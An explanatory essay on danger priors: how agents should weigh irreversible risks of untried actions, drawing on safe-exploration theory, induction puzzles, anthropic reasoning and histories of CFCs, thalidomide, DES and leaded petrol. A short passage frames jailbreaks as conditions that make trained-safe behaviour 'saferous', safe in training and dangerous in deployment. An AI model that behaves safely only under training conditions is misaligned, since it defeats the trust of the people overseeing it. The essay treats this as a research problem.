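# Danger priors for capable agents acting beyond human experience

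## The problem of choosing actions no one has tried

A danger prior is an agent's starting belief about how likely untried actions are to cause irreversible harm. Every agent that acts in unfamiliar circumstances has one, whether or not its designers wrote it down, because any way of choosing between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one assumes some level of danger in the unfamiliar one. The choice of prior usually hardly matters, because someone has tried the action before and the agent can correct a bad guess from the record of what happened. It matters a great deal when an agent does new science, builds at an unprecedented scale, or deploys a technology for the first time, because there is no such record and the agent may learn of the danger only by causing the disaster.

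The subject draws on Bayesian statistics and on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards. The example of a frozen pond is enough to introduce the few terms the two fields share.

An *agent* is anything that chooses, such as a woman walking to work who finds a frozen pond across her path. Her *actions* are the options open to her, such as crossing the ice or walking around the pond. The *state* is the condition of the world that affects what happens next, which here includes the thickness of the ice and the side of the pond she is on. The *reward* is a number that scores what she gets, such as the minutes she saves. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about what will follow from each action, given everything that has happened so far. One world-model is that the ice is thick and will hold her, and another is that it is thin and will break.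 Her *prior* is the probability she gives each world-model before she sees the relevant evidence, say 80% for thick ice and 20% for thin.

*Updating by Bayes' rule* means multiplying each world-model's prior probability by the probability of her observation under that model, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a stone bounces off thick ice 95% of the time and off thin ice half the time. She throws a stone onto the pond and it bounces. The products are 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for thick ice and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for thin ice, so after rescaling, thin ice has a probability of about 12%. She would learn more from a heavier stone, and most from stepping onto the ice, but stepping onto it could kill her. The water underneath is a *trap*, a state from which the agent or the world can never recover.

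Traps need not be large. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, with examples ranging from a crashed robotic vehicle and a serious medical error to bioterrorism.

### Heaven or Hell

Most of learning theory excludes traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from. The typical algorithm tries everything, sees what works, and relies on later successes to make up for early mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must make a single choice between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot observe anything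 beforehand that would tell it which is which.

No method of choosing avoids this problem. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and that the left-hand action leads to Heaven in one possible world while the right-hand action does in another. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so whatever procedure it follows, it goes left with the same probability *p* in both. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, and at least one of those numbers is a half or more. Over *T* steps, there is therefore a world in which the agent expects to lose at least *T*/2 compared with an agent that knew which action to take. Researchers call this loss *regret*, and they normally want a guarantee that regret per step shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Here it stays at or above a half however large *T* is. More computing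 power would not help, because the agent can get the missing information only by taking the irreversible step.

Letting the agent stand still changes the calculation but doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that stands still avoids Hell but permanently gives up Heaven.

Every positive result therefore relies on an extra assumption, and Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from all errors, for instance because someone resets it at intervals. Others give it prior knowledge, such as the exact list of actions that cause catastrophe or a fully safe *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in every situation). A third group lets it ask a mentor, a human or trusted policy that chooses or demonstrates an action on request.

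A danger prior is a form of prior knowledge, but it is usually weaker than the list or the safe policy because it consists only of probabilities. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that Bayesian methods also need a prior that contains the true world-model, or something close to it, and an environment simple enough for the agent to compute the update. The first requirement matters because, as in the pond example, a world-model that starts with zero probability stays at zero no matter how many stones bounce.

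### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Holding the agent to a weaker standard does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Asymptotic optimality* requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from its current situation, whatever it did earlier. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no other behaviour would serve it better there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent certain to meet the standard in every computable environment (any world whose probabilities a program could calculate) ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, given one assumption about its actual environment.

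The proof starts with a course of action that the agent has tried, say, seven times without benefit. Some computable world matches the real one so far, but in that world the eighth try brings maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped at seven would miss the reward there and so fail the standard. It has to try an eighth time, and by the same reasoning a ninth. The agent therefore tries everything infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose one of the things it tries destroys it with probability at least ε each time, and the opportunity keeps recurring. Its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as *n* grows. If ε is one in a thousand, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

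The agent survives only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, which is a fair description for an advanced agent in the real world. For example, an autopilot with no way to crash the aircraft would hardly have enough control to fly it.

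The theorem relies on an assumption called "No Heaven", which rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment, because an agent that had reached such a state could reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even where the assumption fails. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that need only become optimal on average over time.

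"Every computable environment" includes worlds where gravity reverses next week, and nobody needs an agent that is sure to do well in those. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. His choice seems right, but it depended on already having a view about falling. The theorem can be read as largely a result about priors. Where destruction remains possible, an agent keeps its life and abilities only by treating some possibilities as too unlikely to be worth testing.

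A Bayesian agent can stop exploring, as a small example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that these rewards will never start. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. But once it has tried the action at step 100 and received nothing, the probability that the rewards will never start has risen to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stay with the known action. Nothing in this example is lethal, and the agent stops only because trying the uncertain action loses it reward. If that action were lethal instead of unprofitable, the prior would still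 determine how far the agent explores before it stops.

### Safe priors and correct priors

A prior is *safe* if an agent that acts on it stays out of traps. It is *correct* if its probabilities match the world, so that about one in a hundred of the actions it rates at a 1% risk of leading to a trap does lead to one. A correct prior is not necessarily safe.

Suppose the ice on the pond gives way under one crossing in a hundred, and the woman knows this. A day on which she gets across is worth 1 to her, a day of walking round is worth 1/2, and drowning ends all reward. If she discounts each day by 0.9, walking round forever adds up to 5 and crossing forever to about 9.1. So she crosses, and over 200 crossings she has an 87% chance of drowning, even though her prior is correct. Her neighbour believes that anyone who steps on the ice dies at once. He overestimates the risk by a factor of a hundred,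 but because of that belief he walks round every day and never drowns.

If the woman discounts by 0.99 instead of 0.9, the totals become 50 for walking round and about 49.7 for crossing, so she walks round too, with the same prior as before. Whether a prior is safe therefore depends partly on how the agent weighs the future, unlike its correctness, which depends only on the prior and the world. Anyone judging a danger prior needs to know what kind of agent will use it.

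*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent with this prior starts with a strong belief that if it departs from a chosen policy, it will receive zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields a reward that stays above some fixed positive level, the agent never departs from it, so it never collects the evidence that would show the belief is false.

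The neighbour's error keeps him safe only if the chosen policy happens to be harmless. Leike and Hutter show that the same trick can hold AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected reward, and that loop might involve slowly poisoning the river. The error also loses the neighbour almost half a day's reward every day. Much of the work on pessimism, which means choosing as if the worse of the still-plausible world-models were true, aims for the same safety with less lost reward.

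### Three kinds of novelty

How much an agent must rely on its danger prior depends on whether a situation is new only to the agent or also to humans. If it is new only to the agent, the agent needs to find out what people know. For example, a household robot may never have encountered bleach and ammonia under the same sink, but people know that mixing them gives off toxic gas.

Other situations are new to humans but covered by established theory. Engineers designing a bridge with a longer span than any yet built can calculate the loads using mechanics that has held up in thousands of other structures. Their estimate of the danger is as good as the theory and measurements they use.

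Other situations are new to theory, either because no accepted account predicts what will happen or because rival accounts predict different things. A material that behaves in a way no physicist can explain is an example. The agent can't reliably calculate the outcome in these situations, so it must rely almost entirely on its prior. An *unprecedented regime* is a range of situations for which neither the agent nor any human has observed outcomes. It may be of either sort, so the long bridge and the unexplained material both belong to unprecedented regimes.

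A system that only reproduced recorded human work would mostly encounter things that people already knew about, even if they were new to the system. Given events in 2026, that is a poor description of current AI systems, though developers' claims need to be distinguished from confirmed findings.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of theorems, independently certified the statement and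 the proof as correct. Claude's share of the work has not been independently confirmed. The claim that Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end is Alpöge's own, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

Formal recognition is slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. A human may also have solved the problem first. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

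The evidence is thinner for a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The company said that an unreleased model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. On 10 November, five outside physicists on a committee that OpenAI convened said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. That proof was still unpublished when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared in November.

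These results are in mathematics, where a checker can test a new claim before anyone acts on it and a wrong proof does no lasting damage. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability that produced them does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

Biology has no such checker. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses related to phi X174, a small virus that infects bacteria, then made the DNA and put it into bacteria. The study appeared in *Science* in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* later reported that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked, and that some of the new viruses reproduced faster than phi X174. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make work. Some scientists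 said people could misuse the technique, according to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

Existing theory only partly covers the designs. They are close relatives of natural viruses, and biologists know a good deal about the family, but the team learned which 16 would work by building all 285. They could take this approach because they had chosen viruses that cannot infect people, which limited the possible harm before anyone knew what any of the designs would do.

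## Why past experience cannot settle which new actions are dangerous

Building all 285 virus designs showed the researchers how often designs of that kind work. An agent can estimate a rate of harm the same way, by counting outcomes over many trials. If *n* trials have all been harmless, statisticians use the *rule of three* to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. If each trial carried a 1% chance of harm, the chance of 300 harmless trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate of harm would make that chance even smaller.

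The rule requires many trials when the possible harm is grave. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million harmless trials. The trials must also be independent. If 300 people cross the frozen pond on the same morning, they all rely on the same ice, so their crossings are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials must also be of the same kind as the new action. Safe crossings on foot in January are little evidence that the ice will hold in March, or under a truck. Someone who wants to apply the rule to an untried action has to argue that it is similar enough to the actions in the record, and more trials of those actions don't show that it is.

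### A puzzle with 19 numbers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows how little past experience settles without such an argument. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. An observer learns that the rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it turns 0 into.

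Because 16 numbers remain untested and each could become any of 19 values, 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Exactly 19¹⁵ of those rules turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into each of the other 18 values, so counting them gives no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would guess. Results like this are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because they imply that a learner can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others.

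One of the rival rules is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12. The product is zero at each of the three observed numbers, so the rule fits them perfectly, and it turns 0 into 9. It looks contrived. Learning theory recommends small families of rules, because a large family can fit three observations far too easily. The simpler rule belongs to the family of 361 straight lines, while there are 130,321 cubic curves. However, Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of exactly 361 rules that contains the contrived one. Preferring the straight lines to that family therefore requires a reason other than the three observations or the size of the family.

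Suppose there are 301 possible actions, each either harmful or harmless, and an agent has tried 300 of them without harm. Only two ways of labeling all 301 actions harmful or harmless fit this record, and they differ only in the label of the last action. If the agent started out treating every labeling as equally likely, it now gives the last action a 50% chance of being harmful, the same as before its first trial.

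Another agent could instead assume that a single unknown rate of harm governs all the actions, and treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the same 300 trials, Bayes' rule gives the last action a 1 in 302 chance of being harmful, or about 0.33%. Both agents could claim to have started with no opinion, but the second learned from the trials only because it assumed in advance that the actions were alike.

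Extrapolation can still work. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that living things and machines often learn well, but they argue that this success always depends partly on a preference the learner had before seeing the data.

### Learning which preferences work

One could reply that we can also learn from experience which extrapolations to prefer. Chemists have learned over many decades which ones hold up, and they could use that knowledge to judge the next one.

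Ebtekar and colleagues answer by applying the same counting argument to whole problems, treating each past problem as a single observation and its complete solution as the outcome. However many problems a learner has solved, every possible solution to the next one fits the record in equally many ways. Learning how to learn therefore also needs a starting preference.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers. Each day, every creature applies its rule to the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that return those three numbers unchanged. If the original population contained every rule in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 passes a fourth test on a new number, which is no better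 than guessing. The survivors do better only if simple rules were more common at the start. The researchers think real evolution had this advantage, because molecules can form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

A long history of successful safety judgements is good evidence only to someone who already expects the next case to resemble the earlier ones. That expectation is often reasonable, but it is part of the danger prior and has to be defended as a prior.

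### Safe and "saferous"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds not examined by then. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) explains that the riddle builds on David Hume's older argument that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Goodman also asks which regularities are fit to project into the future at all.

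Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the riddle to AI safety. They take any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training but not once people use it, and define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a system on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones, because the two are identical during training. They add that most jailbreaks, the tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

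The condition need not be far-fetched. When a chemical reaction gives off heat, the heat it produces grows with the volume of the vessel, while the heat that escapes grows with the surface area. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much but has only four times the surface area. The reaction might therefore be harmless in every flask but explode in a tank, which would make it saferous, with "the vessel is small enough to shed the heat" as the condition.

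Flask trials can't distinguish "safe" from "saferous". Suppose an agent gives "safe" a probability of 90% and "saferous" 10%, then runs a trial in a flask that turns out harmless. That result had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, whether the agent runs one trial, 300 or 3 million. The trials are still worth doing because they rule out a reaction that explodes in one flask in ten, but they don't show whether the reaction is safe in the tank.

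Briggs (2015), in *The Problem Of Grue Isn't*, thinks the riddle comes from a confusion about causes. We expect emeralds to stay green because of what makes them green, and a date wouldn't change that. He points out that a grue-like prediction succeeds for autumn leaves, which are green before a certain time of year and red after it.

This is a good answer for leaves, and for the tank, where anyone who understands heat can work out the danger without seeing an explosion. But it relies on knowing the causes. If no accepted theory explains a material, an agent doesn't know whether that material resembles an emerald or a leaf.

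### Preferring the shorter program

If some preference is unavoidable, the best-known candidate is a preference for simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact version, in which every hypothesis is a computer program that generates predictions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its probability. This is called a *universal prior* because it gives every computable hypothesis some probability. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output, but researchers use it as an ideal to compare real learners with.

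"Saferous" seems to lose under this rule, because its program needs extra bits to describe the condition. There are two difficulties, however.

The penalty that a simplicity prior places on a dangerous hypothesis may be small. If an action is safe only under a condition that takes 10 bits to describe, the hypothesis that says so has about a thousandth of the probability of the hypothesis that the action is always safe, and trials that all meet the condition never reduce that ratio. One in a thousand is not reassuring if the harm is irreversible. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that under such a prior the future becomes ambiguous whenever a short test can distinguish the present moment from everything before it. They also cite a proof that an agent's confidence that things will *always* go well can grow more slowly than any computable function, though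 its confidence about the near future typically grows much sooner.

An agent's prediction about an untried action also depends on whether it treats the action as the next step in an old series or as the start of a new one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland compare two predictors that use Solomonoff's method and have seen the same long run of zeros. The probability of a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer if the predictor treats the next digit as a continuation, but never falls below a fixed positive level if it treats the run as background information and starts a new sequence.

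The other difficulty is that a definition's length depends on the language. In a language where "saferous" and its opposite are basic words, "safe" needs the long definition, "saferous while the condition holds, and the opposite of saferous when it doesn't". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that *any* prior is a preference for simplicity in some language, since a designer can always give the shortest names to the hypotheses that the prior favours.

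Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring programs that are short given everything the predictor can already access, instead of searching for absolute simplicity. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but "text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it for a reader who owns a copy. Similarly, an agent with a chemistry library needs only a short description to specify that large vessels shed heat poorly. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can beat this ideal one by a large margin only if its code contains extra information about the data, and that no short program can reliably create such information. On this view, improving a danger prior requires giving the agent relevant information, because cleverness cannot substitute for it.

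The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for an agent facing traps. It limits the total loss over a series of predictions, and the loss on each prediction is larger the less probability the predictor gave to what happened. Suppose the rival's code contains 20 bits of information about the data, including the fact that the tank explodes. The ideal predictor could give the explosion a probability of one in a million and still stay within a 20-bit limit. A weather forecaster would soon make up for one such mistake, but an agent that filled the tank would not get the chance. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their bound fails when the predictor has to commit to a definite answer instead of a probability, as an agent must when it acts.

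### How a universal prior can go wrong

For prediction alone, switching languages changes the number of errors by at most a fixed amount, so enough data eventually outweighs the choice of language. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that no such guarantee is possible for agents that act. Its main example is the dogmatic prior.

The construction adds one special world to an ordinary universal prior. This world looks normal until the agent departs from the chosen policy, then gives zero reward forever. Suppose the special world starts with about 99% of the probability. While the agent follows the policy, the special world and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations, so by Bayes' rule the 99% never changes. Departing can earn reward only if the agent is not in the special world, so on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing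 is worth at most about 0.01. The agent therefore stays with the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

The result is a grue problem that persists because the agent never departs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by giving every possible world a twin that punishes departures and weighting the twin much more heavily than the original.

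A universal prior can also make an agent reckless. Leike and Hutter describe one that assigns 99.9% probability to a world where a particular first action leads to maximal reward forever and the alternative leads to no reward. An agent with this prior would take that action immediately, and if the action were lethal in the real world, the agent would have had no warning.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their worst examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that a designer could use to avoid them. One suggestion is to accept a language only if short programs can translate between it and an ordinary reference language in both directions. They estimate that translating from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one in the example above takes a program of about 7 bits. The program for the reverse direction is roughly as long as the protected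 policy, which is tiny for a policy like "do nothing". So a prior that deters an agent from doing anything at all could pass the test, and someone would still have to choose the reference language.

### When an agent can learn about traps safely

Even with a reasonable prior, an agent may have no safe way to find out which world it is in. A prior is *learnable* if some algorithm's regret per step, averaged over the worlds in the prior, shrinks to zero as the agent comes to weigh the distant future almost as much as the present.

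Priors that contain traps are in general unlearnable. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, an agent that gives the two worlds even odds still averages a regret of half the maximum reward per step, however patient it is.

A prior with traps can still be learnable if the agent can find out about the traps without falling into them. Suppose the woman at the pond can drill into the ice from the bank, which takes a day and shows whether the ice will hold her all winter. If she discounts by 0.99 per day, the lost day accounts for 1% of the total value at stake, and if she discounts by 0.999, it accounts for 0.1%. Her regret shrinks towards zero as she becomes more patient.

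Deciding whether a prior has this property is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers therefore look for special cases where the property is easy to check.

Much depends on whether the real world usually gives harmless warnings before traps. There is reason to think it often does, because physical laws are the same across places and times, most local disturbances die away, and small things often behave like larger versions of themselves, which is why engineers test models in wind tunnels. But an organism that reproduces can spread instead of dying away, and a chemical reaction in a large tank can behave differently from the same reaction in a flask. An algorithm that relies on warnings isn't safe to use until someone has reason to believe that the real world provides them.

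### Do survivors underestimate disasters?

Records of disasters also omit the worst ones, because nobody is left to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, with examples including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. For events certain to extinguish humanity, it says we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

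Humans would observe a past without human extinction however dangerous that past had been, so this observation seems to be no evidence of how dangerous it was. By this reasoning, getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was low, or even make it more likely that it was.

Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and a hypothetical example shows why. If there were 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 99% chance of destroying its inhabitants within a century, and 1,000 safer ones with a 10% chance, about 10 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants a century later. Every survivor would remember a past without extinction, but only 10 of the 910 inhabited planets would be dangerous. A survivor who started with even odds should therefore now put the chance of living on a dangerous planet at about 1.1%.

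Survivors can never observe their own extinction, but they are also much more likely to exist where the risk is low. A commenter in the online discussion *against anthropic shadow* argues that these effects cancel exactly, so survivors should draw the same conclusion as they would from the historical record alone.

Some philosophers reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers who exist, a principle called the self-sampling assumption. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the anthropic shadow disappears under this principle as well. The shadow can return under a very particular choice of which observers to include in the draw, but a conclusion that depends on such a choice is hard to rely on.

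The critics seem to be right about a survivor judging the risk on their own planet, but ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem for anyone estimating a rate across many cases. A surveyor who visited only the 910 inhabited planets would find no extinctions, although 1,090 of the original 2,000 had suffered one. An agent that learned about industrial accidents only from companies still in business could likewise underestimate how common they are.

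If survival does count as evidence, humanity has a record of roughly 300,000 years to draw on. The rule of three, applied with each year as a trial with the same risk, puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000. That limit covers hazards that were present throughout, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but not a chemical or organism that someone makes for the first time next year.

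## Technologies whose worst harms no earlier assessment had flagged

In 1928 the engineer Thomas Midgley and his team at General Motors chose a new refrigerant because it looked safer than those in use. Home refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these poisonous gases sometimes killed people in their sleep. The new gas was a *chlorofluorocarbon* (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley presented it to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and putting out a candle with his breath.

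CFC refrigerants were neither flammable nor, as animal tests confirmed, very poisonous. Earlier refrigerants had posed these dangers, and the tests for them were good, but they could not show what happens to the gas decades after it escapes. CFCs don't dissolve in rain or react much in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart in the stratosphere, more than 20 km up. A chemist in 1930 could have shone ultraviolet light on a flask of the gas and seen it release chlorine. The result would have meant little, because nobody suggested until the 1970s that chlorine could thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

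In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. In their account, a freed chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting ClO then reacts with a lone oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine is not used up, one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

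The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed a voluntary limit on production a year later, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Computer models then predicted smaller losses of ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 but at only 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been about a third thinner in recent Octobers than in earlier decades. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software marked such low readings as suspect, in effect giving a loss of that size a very low prior probability. The scientists responsible were still checking the readings when the British paper appeared.

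The models had treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases in which most of the chlorine ended up in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. But in the Antarctic winter the stratosphere cools below about −78 °C, cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and give off chlorine gas. The gas builds up in the dark until spring, when sunlight splits it into single chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and measurements from research aircraft provided strong evidence for it in 1987.

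It therefore took 44 years from Midgley's demonstration for anyone to recognize the danger, and another 11 to discover its worst form. CFCs had a second unexpected effect. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) reports that in 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan identified them as powerful greenhouse gases.

### Harm to people outside the tests

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. Its main attraction was safety. People often died from overdoses of the sleeping pills then in use, whereas mice survived enormous doses of thalidomide. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

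Grünenthal had not tested thalidomide on pregnant animals. Such tests would have been worthwhile but might well have missed the harm, because rats and mice turned out to be largely resistant to it, unlike rabbits and monkeys. Researchers discovered much of the reason only in 2018. The drug causes human cells to destroy a protein that an embryo needs to form limbs, and a small difference in the rodent version of another protein mostly prevents this. In humans the dangerous period runs from about 20 to 36 days after conception, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant.

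In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a children's doctor in Hamburg, warned Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, that mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs had taken the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. In December *The Lancet* published a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had independently noticed the same thing. By then the drug had been on sale for four years and had harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth. The first known victim, a Grünenthal employee's child, was born in December 1956, before the drug went on sale.

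Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suspected that it might harm a fetus before that harm was known. She had seen reports that it damaged nerves in adults, so she asked the company that wanted to sell it for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, and kept it off the US market. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* recommends that anyone who finds one harmful property in a chemical should suspect others. It adds that the absence of quick, obvious effects doesn't show that a chemical is safe, since CFCs had none.

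The worst effect of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen first made in Britain in 1938, took much longer to discover. The FDA approved DES in 1947 for preventing miscarriages. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago published a trial with about 1,600 pregnant women, half of whom had received a placebo, and found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors went on prescribing it for almost two more decades.

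In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw in women so young. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the mothers of 32 healthy women of the same ages had. The FDA advised against using DES in pregnancy that November, 24 years after approving it. Researchers had known since 1938 that DES could cause tumours in mice that received it, so cancer in the women who took it was a foreseeable risk. The European Environment Agency says that harm to their children "came as a complete surprise".

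The Chicago trial ended at birth, so it could not have revealed this cancer. Following the children into adulthood would probably have missed it too. Later studies put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, and roughly 400 were born in the trial. The chance of finding no cases would have been 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%.

### Warnings that people ignored

People warned about asbestos and leaded petrol almost from the start. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the harm asbestos dust did to workers, but the European Union did not agree on a general ban until 1999. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, gives a projected total of 500,000 deaths by 2029 in six western European countries. Yet the inspector's warning concerned damage to the lungs and did not cover mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after someone breathes in the dust. Doctors established that asbestos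 causes it only around 1960.

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey became delirious and died. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned publicly of slow poisoning on a vast scale, but in 1926 a government committee found no grounds for a ban. It asked for further studies, and over the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research. Drivers in the United States could buy leaded petrol until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

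Two collections from the European Environment Agency discuss these histories. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) asked specialists on 14 hazards when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what the results cost. The second, published in January 2013, contains 20 case studies, including one on leaded petrol (IISD, 2013).

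The agency distinguishes *institutional ignorance*, where somebody has the relevant knowledge but the people deciding do not, from *societal ignorance*, where nobody has it. Better communication can fix the first, while the second requires research, long-term monitoring, and a variety of technologies, so that no single surprise affects everything. Each remedy is nearly useless against the other problem. Better communication could not have helped with CFCs in 1950, because there was no warning to pass on, and calls for further study of lead mainly gave its makers more time.

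Some failures combine the two, as with BSE, or mad cow disease, in Britain. After vets identified the disease in 1986, the government repeatedly pointed to a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. A favoured explanation at the time was that cattle had caught it from sheep, yet according to the agency, researchers did not begin testing whether this was possible until 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle people were eating.

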